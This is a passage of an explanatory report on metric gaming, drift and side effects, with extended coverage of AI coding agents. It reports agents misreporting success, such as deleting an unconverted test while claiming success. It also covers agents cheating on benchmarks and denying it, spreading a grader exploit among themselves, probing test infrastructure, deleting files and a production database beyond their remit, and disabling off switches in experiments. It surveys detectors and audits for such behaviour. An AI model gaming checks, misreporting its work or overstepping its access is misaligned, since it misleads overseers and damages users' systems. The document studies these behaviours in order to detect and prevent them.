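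The regulator cannot calculate λ from the reports, because a reported rate of 10% could be entirely true or entirely invented. It can establish only that λ is at least 5 for Insurer 1 and at least 3.66 for Insurer 2, which again makes the wrong insurer look worse. Comparing the insurers on the same members gives the right order. With Insurer 1's members, Insurer 2 would report 6.7%, compared with the 10% that Insurer 1 reports. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this comparison always ranks the insurers correctly.

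Nobody observes what one insurer would have reported about another's members, so a model has to estimate it. The version that did best in their main tests works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict whether a person receives the diagnosis, given the person's characteristics and insurer. Give more weight to people who are unusual for their insurer, so that the insurers' members look more alike.
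2. Take the same group of people and predict their diagnoses under each insurer in turn.
3. Rank the insurers by the average predicted rate. The highest is the first candidate for an audit.

Chang and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with 20 insurers, where they knew which five gamed the most. When the insurers' members differed a lot, seven audits chosen by the method caught an average of 86% of those five. Seven chosen by looking for statistical outliers caught 52%, and seven chosen at random would catch 35%. When the members differed most, ranking insurers by payments did worse than chance over the full range of audit numbers. When the members did not differ, the new method had no advantage over the outlier method.

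The simulations were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, but real data may not. The method assumes that the data record every relevant difference between members, that similar people appear under every insurer, and that all insurers face the same payments and costs. It also treats any remaining difference in diagnosis rates as gaming. If one insurer's doctors test for diabetes more thoroughly, they will find more real cases, and the method will rank that insurer as a worse offender. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against unfounded accusations.

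Their test on real data is much weaker. They used records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance system for older Americans, to rank the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes, and compared this ranking with 104 other state statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that such providers upcode more. But the strongest was only 0.294 (*p* = 0.036), and about five of 104 unrelated statistics would have a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance. The method also needs truthful information about patients, and this analysis used the previous year's diagnoses. If providers had exaggerated those too, their patients would have looked sicker, which would have hidden some of the gaming.

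Evaluators can easily compare coding agents fairly by giving them all the same tasks. But agents differ in ability, so applying this method to visible test scores would rank the most skilled agent as the one that cheats most.

### Reading an agent's transcript

AI agents usually leave a fuller record than teachers or ambulance crews. A transcript can list every command an agent ran and every file it opened, and it often includes the model's written reasoning. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one case, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format and deleted a test it had failed to convert. It noted the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that it had converted the tests, so the problem was visible in the transcript but not in the final message.

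Gaming is hard to find in a long record of an agent's work. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, Meta's test of whether language models can find it. The benchmark contains 169 runs by AI agents doing research tasks. In 41 of them, the agent exploited the scoring on its own. In the other 128, Meta's researchers inserted the exploit and adjusted the later outputs to match. Human reviewers marked the exact commands involved. Half of the runs are more than a million characters long, and the average run has 264 commands, but a run typically contains only one cheating command.

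A detector of cheating commands can fail by missing some or by flagging normal ones. *Recall* is the share of cheating commands that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged commands that are cheating. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. A detector could get that score with recall and precision both at about 65%, or with 92% recall and 50% precision. Meta's own Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and no other model reached 53. Some models flagged many normal commands, while others flagged few normal commands but missed much of the cheating.

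The judge that worked well for Gabor and colleagues had an easier task, since it assessed single solutions and succeeded in unambiguous cases. Other researchers vary the task to make detection easier or more reliable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts exploits into 54 categories and tests detectors on 517 transcripts, emphasising comparing transcripts over judging each one in isolation. This resembles Jacob and Levitt's approach, in which a class looks suspicious only in comparison with others.

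Another option is to plant exploits and detect their use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to ordinary coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids the errors of human and AI judges, but the measured rate of gaming covers only the planted exploits. Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

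Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose 20 runs in 1,000 involve gaming, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 runs with gaming and 49 without, so 27% of its alarms will be correct. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to read the transcript, since automatically penalising every flagged run would mostly penalise legitimate work.

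### How often current models game their tasks

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

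The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but small differences between models mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide very different patterns of cheating. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer might be able to fix the first model's one serious weakness, but the second model's cheating is unpredictable.

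The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of its examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did free up the space, so this is more a side effect than gaming, and a count limited to false scores would leave it out.

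The amount of cheating an audit finds also depends on the models' instructions and how thorough the search is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had every transcript audited. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One earlier audit of the same benchmark reported cheating in 0.3% of transcripts, and another in 3.4% of successful ones. These audits covered other runs and did not all use the same denominator, but such a large gap suggests that they also missed a lot of cheating.

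Strict instructions that listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test, so an audit that looked only for web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

### Channels missing from the map

The rule Everitt and colleagues proved applies to the diagram as drawn, so it can exclude an incentive only if the diagram has no missing arrows. Someone who forgot that the coding agent had access to GCC would have drawn no path through the leaked answers, and the diagram would have looked falsely reassuring.

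The optimiser can also search for gaming channels much harder than the people who tried to list them. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes its exploit had spread among the others. When agents share what they find, a channel that only one in a hundred would discover can soon affect a large part of the results.

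Comparing lists of gaming channels made separately by two teams gives a rough estimate of how many channels both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 channels, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's channels. If it is equally likely to find any channel, its 10 are about half of the total, which is therefore about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is usually too low, because a channel that is hard for one team to imagine is often hard for the other as well. An adversarial search, in which people or AI systems try to raise the score dishonestly, can find some of the missing channels.

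People who work with a metric every day may know of gaming channels that an outsider would miss, as the ambulance whistle-blowers did. It also helps to investigate any large gain that nobody can explain as a real improvement, even if no known gaming channel explains it either.

An independent measure can reveal gaming through a channel that nobody has identified, because the check works however the score rose. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often crews restart the hearts of patients in cardiac arrest. If response times improve and this rate does not, something may be wrong with the times. But the expected change can be small. A Scottish study they cite found that 6% of cardiac-arrest patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that reaching them all within 8 minutes would raise this to about 8%. To distinguish 8% from 6% at two standard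 errors, a service would need about 1,300 such patients before the change and 1,300 after it.

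## Side effects on what the metric leaves out

An independent measure of the objective can expose a false score, but it cannot detect damage to things outside the objective, such as the files that the coding agent might delete to make room for its compiler. Preventing gaming does not help either, because the agent can do such damage while genuinely trying to meet the objective. Finding side effects requires checking things the metric does not measure.

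### Two tasks and one bonus

Side effects often arise because the measured task competes with unmeasured ones for time or other resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a job has several tasks, a bonus moves effort between them. Factory workers paid per item, for example, may neglect quality or, if inspectors check quality, mistreat the shared machines. The standard theory had treated a job as a single task, so it considered only how a bigger bonus increases effort and makes the worker's income riskier.

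In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, written as a list *t*. This brings the employer a benefit B(*t*) and costs the worker C(*t*). The employer sees only noisy measurements, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on each measurement. The best bonus rates maximise

B(*t*) − C(*t*) − ½ *r* αᵀΣα,

given that workers choose the effort that suits them best. The last term is the cost of making pay unpredictable, where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the measurements.

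Suppose a teacher spends *t*₁ hours preparing lessons on tested skills and *t*₂ hours on untested ones, and the value to pupils is 10√*t*₁ + 10√*t*₂. The teacher is content to work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and working *T* hours has a personal cost of ½(*T* − 10)². The teacher doesn't mind how the hours are split, so on a fixed wage the school can ask for five on each. If the school then pays a bonus of 2 per hour on the tested skills, the teacher works 12 hours and spends them all on those skills, because hours on the untested ones earn no bonus.

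| Pay | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils | Value minus the teacher's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Bonus on tested skills | 12 | 0 | 34.6 | 32.6 |
| Bonus on both, exact measures | 6 | 6 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Bonus on both, noisy measure of untested skills | 6 | 6 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The bonus on tested skills adds two hours of work but reduces the value to pupils by over a fifth. Paying for both skills works well if the school can measure both exactly. In the last row, the measure of untested skills has a noise variance of 2 and *r* is 1, which adds a risk cost of 4 and makes the bonus worse than a fixed wage. A smaller bonus of 0.7 on both skills would be slightly better than none, at 45.5.

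Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it. Sometimes the best bonus is zero, which may help explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Employers can also give the two tasks to different people, or restrict what workers may do. Similarly, a coding agent can be allowed to write only to its own project folder. None of this matters much if the tasks help each other, as when practising tested skills also improves untested ones.

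### What happens to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimises an incomplete metric indefinitely. In the model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the metric covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system continues until the metric is as high as it can be.

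Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the metric omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the metric. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually drives utility below any chosen level. The set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be *compact*, meaning roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The compactness condition is necessary because, whenever it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete metric for which the theorem's conclusion does not hold.

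They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention means A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The metric is A + B, and the system starts at A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, where utility is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 when the metric reaches its maximum, with A and B at 7.07 and C and D at zero.

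Utility ends slightly below its starting point. With this constraint, the system has no reason to push diversity below zero, because doing so would use up resources. The unlimited loss in the second theorem requires a world where lowering an omitted attribute always frees more resources. The theorem also describes the limit of endless optimisation of a fixed metric, so it does not show how soon the harm begins.

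Holding the omitted attributes constant is safe, because any gain in a correctly weighted metric is then a real gain. But in the example it leaves no room for improvement. With C and D fixed at 7, A and B are already as high as they can go, so utility stays at 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by checking regularly and then changing the metric or switching the system off. In the example, people would let the system run until all four attributes equal 5. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy most of the diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only sure protection against that is to switch it off immediately.

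### Pupils far from the pass mark

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, schools were judged largely by how many pupils reached a "proficient" mark, a measure that leaves out any progress that doesn't take a pupil across the mark. Suppose the mark is 60 and an hour of extra help raises a pupil's score by one point. With 30 hours to spare, a teacher can get ten pupils from 57 to 60, or one pupil from 40 to 60 with ten hours left over. Helping a pupil who already scores 80 adds nothing to the count.

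*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's schools after the No Child Left Behind Act took effect in 2002 and after the district introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the lowest-achieving. Slides by Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) include a press quotation: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Staff were also told to cross off those who would pass anyway and concentrate on the rest.

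As far as the tests can show, the pupils in the middle did learn more, so this is not simply gaming. The study shows that the weakest pupils missed these gains, but not that they got worse. Whether neglecting the other pupils was a side effect depends on the district's objective. It was a side effect if the district wanted as many pupils as possible to reach a basic standard. If the district wanted every pupil to improve, the pass rate was a poor metric from the start. The ambulance target had the same flaw, since reaching a patient in 9 minutes counted the same as reaching them in 15.

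### Measuring what changed

Measuring a side effect requires a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare the result with. The simplest baseline is the state before the work began. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record a digital fingerprint of every file before and after an agent's run to find any that changed or went missing. This comparison cannot show what the agent read, or what it changed and then restored, so they also log the agent's actions.

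Most of the changes will be ones the user wanted, so the next step is to list the *authorised changes*. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the damage in a run as

*W* \ (*A*ₑ ∪ *A*ᵢ),

meaning every change in *W*, the set that the agent made, except those that the user authorised (*A*ₑ) and minor bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read (*A*ᵢ). In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked support ticket. The client got a reply, so an ordinary test would record a success, but nobody had asked for the comment.

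When people cannot list every permitted change, they can use a *counter-metric*, a second measure that should get worse if someone improves the first by causing unacceptable harm elsewhere. A factory that pays per item might track machine repairs, and a school with a pass-rate target might track the progress of its weakest pupils. A count of unauthorised changes also needs a counter-metric, because an agent could avoid making any by constantly asking for permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore estimates how often each model asked an unnecessary question instead of doing a clear task. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 17.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the fewest unauthorised changes, had the highest rate.

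### Penalising impact

Some researchers have tried to build a general dislike of side effects into an agent's reward, so that nobody has to list them. The agent receives its task reward minus β × *d*, where *d* measures its impact and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options that an action removes:

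*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline, and the sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. R(*s*; *x*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*.

Suppose there are ten states, all within reach if the agent does nothing. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.1 for pushing a box to one side, which puts one state permanently out of reach, and 0.6 for pushing it into a corner, which puts six out of reach. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with the cruder penalty took a shortcut that left the box stuck in the corner, while agents with relative reachability avoided it.

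*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward that the agent could still earn on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

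If doing nothing leaves two goals worth 10 and 6, and an action changes those values to 7 and 8, the total absolute change is 5 and the scaling term is 16. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.21. The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the designer wants. In a small grid world, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

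The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that expects to be switched off from disabling the switch, because doing so would increase what it could achieve. Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. But penalising gains can also deter improvements that people would welcome.

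The choice of baseline creates incentives of its own:

| Baseline | Problem | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that it did not cause | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It saves a vase from the end of a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
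| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty can miss delayed effects | Disabling an off switch costs almost nothing if shutdown is still a step away |

Comparing the latest action with doing nothing avoids the first two problems and worked best overall in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. To catch delayed effects, the agent must also predict what would happen over the following steps. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, comparing only the immediate choice gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, although counting the full effect would give 250.

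"Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline in some settings. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car has no impact worth penalising. Exact relative reachability also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids, and it treats every state as equally valuable.

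The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a low λ allowed side effects, while any λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

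### Side effects in AI agents

Three 2026 studies measured side effects from ordinary requests, with no attempt to trick the agent into doing harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

The second figure should be read with care because 192 of the 252 supposedly successful runs with unauthorised changes came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email when two fitted the description. The correct response in these tasks was to ask, so any change counted as unauthorised. The tasks also had no goal conditions, so every run automatically counted as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes.

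The rate also depends partly on a strict definition of authorisation. Three people reviewed 106 of the changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. When three models were told to ask before making external or unspecified changes, they made 52–71% fewer unauthorised changes on a subset of tasks, but the share of goals they met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

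Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, report much higher rates for coding agents. In one task, the agent had to write a script that merged one file into another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. It did this by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to touch. Across 150 tasks, four leading agents produced correct results in 95.1% of runs, but 58.2% of all runs were correct and also caused the specified harm.

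That figure does not estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues used AI models to reword ordinary tasks until an agent completed them but also did damage, then kept the 150 best examples. People reviewed 25 of these and judged 84% valid. The benchmark does show that the failures carry over to stronger models, since none of the four agents was used to build it.

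Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on 500 scenarios, using four coding tools with various models. In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Agents using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in the tool Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

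They also tested the effect of stating in the request what the agent may do. On 76 scenarios, removing this statement raised the rate for three models in Claude Code from 0–3.9% to 15.8–21.1%. For one of these models, the difference was 17.1 points on these scenarios but 2.6 on the more varied main set. A benchmark that states what the agent may do may therefore make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users, though this also suggests that users should include such a statement.

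The studies count different things as harm:

| Study | Counts as harm | Leaves out | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Any change outside the authorised list, however minor | Reading private information | 15.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | One specified kind of damage, still present at the end | Temporary changes and all other damage | 58.2%, with the task also done correctly |
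| Qu and colleagues | Out-of-scope changes and reading of sensitive files, if a rule covers them | Actions that no rule covers | 0.2–27.7% for the models tested in all four tools |

If an agent opened a colleague's password file and changed nothing, only Qu and colleagues' approach would count it. Their automatic rules caught every real case in a sample of 50 runs, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. The three rates are therefore not comparable, and newer models have since appeared.

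### A side-effect register

For the compiler task, the user can combine these methods in a *side-effect register*, a table of what the agent could damage and what it may change. The user fills in the first three columns before the run and the last two afterwards. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Before the run | Permitted change | After the run | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | 12 files | Any | 340 files | Accept |
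| All other files on the shared disk | 8,410 files, with fingerprints | None | 3 missing, 1 edited | Check the log, then restore the 3 |
| Permissions and settings | Saved copy | None | One folder open to everyone | Reverse |
| Passwords and keys | List of locations | None, and no reading | Agent opened one key file | Replace the key |
| Messages to other people | None sent | None | None sent | None needed |
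| Computing time | None used | Up to 40 hours | 31 hours used | Accept |
| Questions to the user (counter-metric) | None | Up to 5 | 1 asked | Accept |

The second row covers every file outside the project, so it can catch damage that nobody thought to list, but it will also catch changes the agent did not make. Here the log shows that the agent deleted the three missing files to free up space, and that a colleague edited the fourth during the run. Without the log, the user would have blamed the agent for all four.

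The user should report these results next to the visible and held-out pass rates. Subtracting them from the pass rate would mean deciding how many passed tests a deleted file is worth, and combining several metrics into one score always raises this difficulty. If the agent causes harm that no row covers, such as slowing down a colleague's program, the user should add a row for it before the next run.

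Restoring files requires a backup that the agent cannot reach. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, together with the backup stored on the same volume.

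## What evidence would confirm or refute drift

When a metric rises faster than an independent measure, drift is only one possible explanation. Anyone who suspects drift should state it as a hypothesis that could prove false. For a coding agent, the hypothesis might be that training against the visible tests makes the visible pass rate a worse guide to how well its programs work. If so, the gap between visible and held-out scores should grow as this training continues, and should grow less in a similar agent that trains for just as long without the visible tests.

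Suppose the agent's visible pass rate rises by 12 points over three months and its held-out pass rate rises by 5. At least five things other than drift could explain some or all of the 7-point difference.

### Rival explanations

If the difference is noise, it should shrink towards zero when the team runs both versions of the agent on fresh tests of each kind. Over many such comparisons, the held-out score should gain more than the visible score about half the time. If the cause is drift, the visible score should keep gaining more.

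The two suites may also *measure different things*. If only the held-out suite tests speed, an agent that has learned to write more correct programs, but no faster ones, will gain more on the visible suite. The team can check this by comparing gains on the features that both suites cover. If the gap vanishes there, it comes from features that only one suite covers. Training on the visible tests may still have caused the gap, by leading the agent to neglect whatever those tests omit. To check, the team can look at the agent that trained without the visible tests. If its programs became faster and the first agent's did not, the visible tests probably caused the neglect.

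A *changed population* can create a gap when the scores at the two dates come from different tasks or people. For example, the held-out tests may now run on larger projects. If this caused the gap, running both versions of the agent on the same projects should close it, whereas a gap caused by drift would remain.

If someone has changed the test, for instance by deleting difficult visible tests, the gap should appear on the date of the change. Drift often builds up gradually, but it can also appear suddenly when an agent discovers an exploit, so scoring the same old programs on both versions of the test is a more reliable check than looking at the date. If the programs score higher on the new version, the test has become easier.

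Finally, the agent may have *misunderstood the task*, perhaps by taking the visible tests as a complete list of what the user wanted. If so, clearer instructions should close most of the gap. This is an alternative to deliberate gaming more than to drift, because the visible score is misleading either way. It still matters, since rewriting the instructions takes much less work than rebuilding the tests.

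Several of these causes can operate together, so it is useful for the team to estimate how much of the 7 points remains after allowing for the others.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

Once people have seen a gap, they can explain almost any later result as drift. They can read a growing gap as worsening drift and a shrinking gap as a sign that the agent has learned to game the held-out tests too, so neither result can test the drift hypothesis.

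Checking many things at once creates a similar problem. A team that compares 20 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent and nothing is wrong. If it then reports only the feature that stood out, the evidence will look much stronger than it is.

The team should therefore write down its test before looking at the results. For the coding agent, the plan might be:

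- **Measure:** the change in the gap between visible and held-out scores on 200 new tasks.
- **Comparison:** an agent that trains for just as long without the visible tests.
- **Prediction:** the gap grows by at least 5 points more in the first agent.
- **Confirmation:** the 95% confidence interval for that extra growth lies entirely above zero.
- **Refutation:** the interval lies entirely below 5 points.

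An interval from 1 to 4 points would support drift but refute the predicted size. An interval from −3 to 9 would be inconclusive, and the team should state this in the plan in advance. Otherwise, it might treat a study that was too small to find drift as evidence that there is none. The 5-point threshold should be the smallest gap that would change the team's decisions.

### State tests and NAEP since 2009

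American state tests can be checked for drift against NAEP, the low-stakes national test, though the evidence is only observational. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes on both tests for the same state, grade and subject, using 628 pairs between 2009 and 2024 and excluding the three-year pandemic interval. On average, the state tests showed 0.045 standard deviations more progress than NAEP, or 0.049 in the periods since 2015. This gap is roughly half the one that earlier studies found in selected states.

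They dealt with two of the rival explanations, a changed population and a changed test, largely through their choice of data. To limit changes in who took the tests, they used NAEP estimates that adjust for excluded pupils, and they dropped state results where fewer than 95% of pupils took part. They also dropped periods in which a state changed its test or pass marks. This removed a lot of data, especially between 2013 and 2015, when only 34 of 204 possible comparisons had a stable state test.

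Noise was a bigger problem, because NAEP tests only a sample of each state's pupils. The *reliability* of its two-year changes was 0.49, so real differences accounted for about half of the variation between states and error for the rest. Since 2015 it has been only 0.38. If a single state's scores rise faster on its own test than on NAEP, that is therefore weak evidence of drift.

Some changes to state tests might have been missing from the data, so Reardon and colleagues searched state documents wherever the two trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. Reviewers who expect to find a changed test may search harder or accept weaker evidence. To guard against this, they added placebo cases in which the trends differed by less than 0.05, and examined every case without knowing which were placebos. They found a small number of real test changes, none among the placebos.

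This makes it less likely that they explained away inconvenient results, but how much less depends on the number of placebos, which they do not give. If 5% of ordinary cases had an unrecorded change, a set of 20 placebos would include no such case 36% of the time.

### From one comparison to many

A simplified calculation shows why pooling matters. Suppose the gap is 0.05 standard deviations and each comparison has a standard error of 0.04, close to the typical error in a state's NAEP change. One comparison gives

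*z* = 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 21% of the time. Averaging 25 independent comparisons divides the standard error by √25, so

*z* = 0.05 / (0.04 / 5) = 6.25,

which chance would almost never produce.

The same arithmetic applies to refuting drift. If 25 comparisons had an average gap of zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.016 to 0.016 and exclude a gap of 0.05. A single comparison with a gap of zero would not exclude a gap of 0.05, because its interval would run from −0.08 to 0.08.

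The *z* of 6.25 assumes that the errors in the 25 comparisons are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, *z* would fall to 2.6. Neighbouring periods also share a year of testing, so an unusually strong NAEP sample in 2011 would make progress look too high from 2009 to 2011 and too low from 2011 to 2013. Reardon and colleagues allow for this in their model.

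The gap also varied between periods. It was 0.056 from 2009 to 2011, −0.001 from 2011 to 2013, and 0.052 from 2022 to 2024. The 2011–13 figure is based on 142 comparisons, and the paper's variance estimates imply a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. A steady gap of 0.05 therefore does not fit that period, and constant pressure on schools does not explain why the gap disappeared.

### Why this does not identify gaming

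A *z* of 6.25 is evidence against chance, but it can't distinguish between the other possible causes. Curriculum differences, coaching, pupil selection and altered answers could each produce the same average gap with the same *z*. Reardon and colleagues therefore describe the gap without naming a cause.

To tell the causes apart, researchers need predictions that differ between them. If coaching is the cause, the gap should be larger where the stakes are higher, and it should remain on topics that both tests cover. Theories of score inflation also imply that the gap should be largest in the early years of a new test. Many states replaced their tests around 2015, but the gap was 0.040 from 2015 to 2017 and 0.055 from 2017 to 2019. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the prediction.

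The data also help separate the claim that state tests overstate progress from the claim that they no longer track it. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation between state and NAEP changes since 2015 was 0.61. It could be as high as 0.87 if state tests contain plausible errors in matching one year's scores to the next, but those errors would hardly change the average gap.

State test results can help to estimate NAEP results. Reardon and colleagues estimate a state's true NAEP change by starting from the national average and adding about 0.23 points for every point by which the change on the state's own test exceeds the average state change. If a state's test rises by 0.10 more than average, the estimate is only about 0.02 above the NAEP average. This method has a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the state's measured NAEP change. Most of the improvement comes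 from how little states' true NAEP changes differ, since predicting the average for every state would give an error of about 0.032.

### Changing the instructions

Several possible causes can fit the same observational data, so the next step is to change one of them and see what happens. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the instructions for a task that a model often gamed. In the results Rogero reproduces, the model gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original instructions. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The rate was 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a long appeal saying that the work would support Alzheimer's research.

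If the model had gamed the task only because it misunderstood what people wanted, these additions should have helped much more. The differences between them mean little, because even with 20 runs for each wording, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points.

None of these instructions named the forbidden shortcut, so misunderstanding could still explain the gaming. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project in which some instructions did name it. OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program that trains a model, while ending with almost the same model. The shortcut was to copy the finished reference model and skip the training. An AI judge found gaming in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it could not copy the reference model and had to train its own made no difference, and neither did a much longer and clearer set of instructions.

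Adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the rate to three runs in ten. The warning did not clarify the task, so the drop suggests that o3 could already distinguish cheating from legitimate methods. With ten runs in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference this large (*p* ≈ 0.003). But the author had tried other wordings first and had tested the judge on only a few examples, so the warning needs another test on new runs.

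Instructions can have a larger effect on other models and tasks. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, strict rules cut cheating by about three-quarters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that explicit prohibitions, or permission to give up on a task, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it. Such a drop does not prove that the models had misunderstood, because they may also take a strict rule as a sign that someone is checking.

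### Closing a channel

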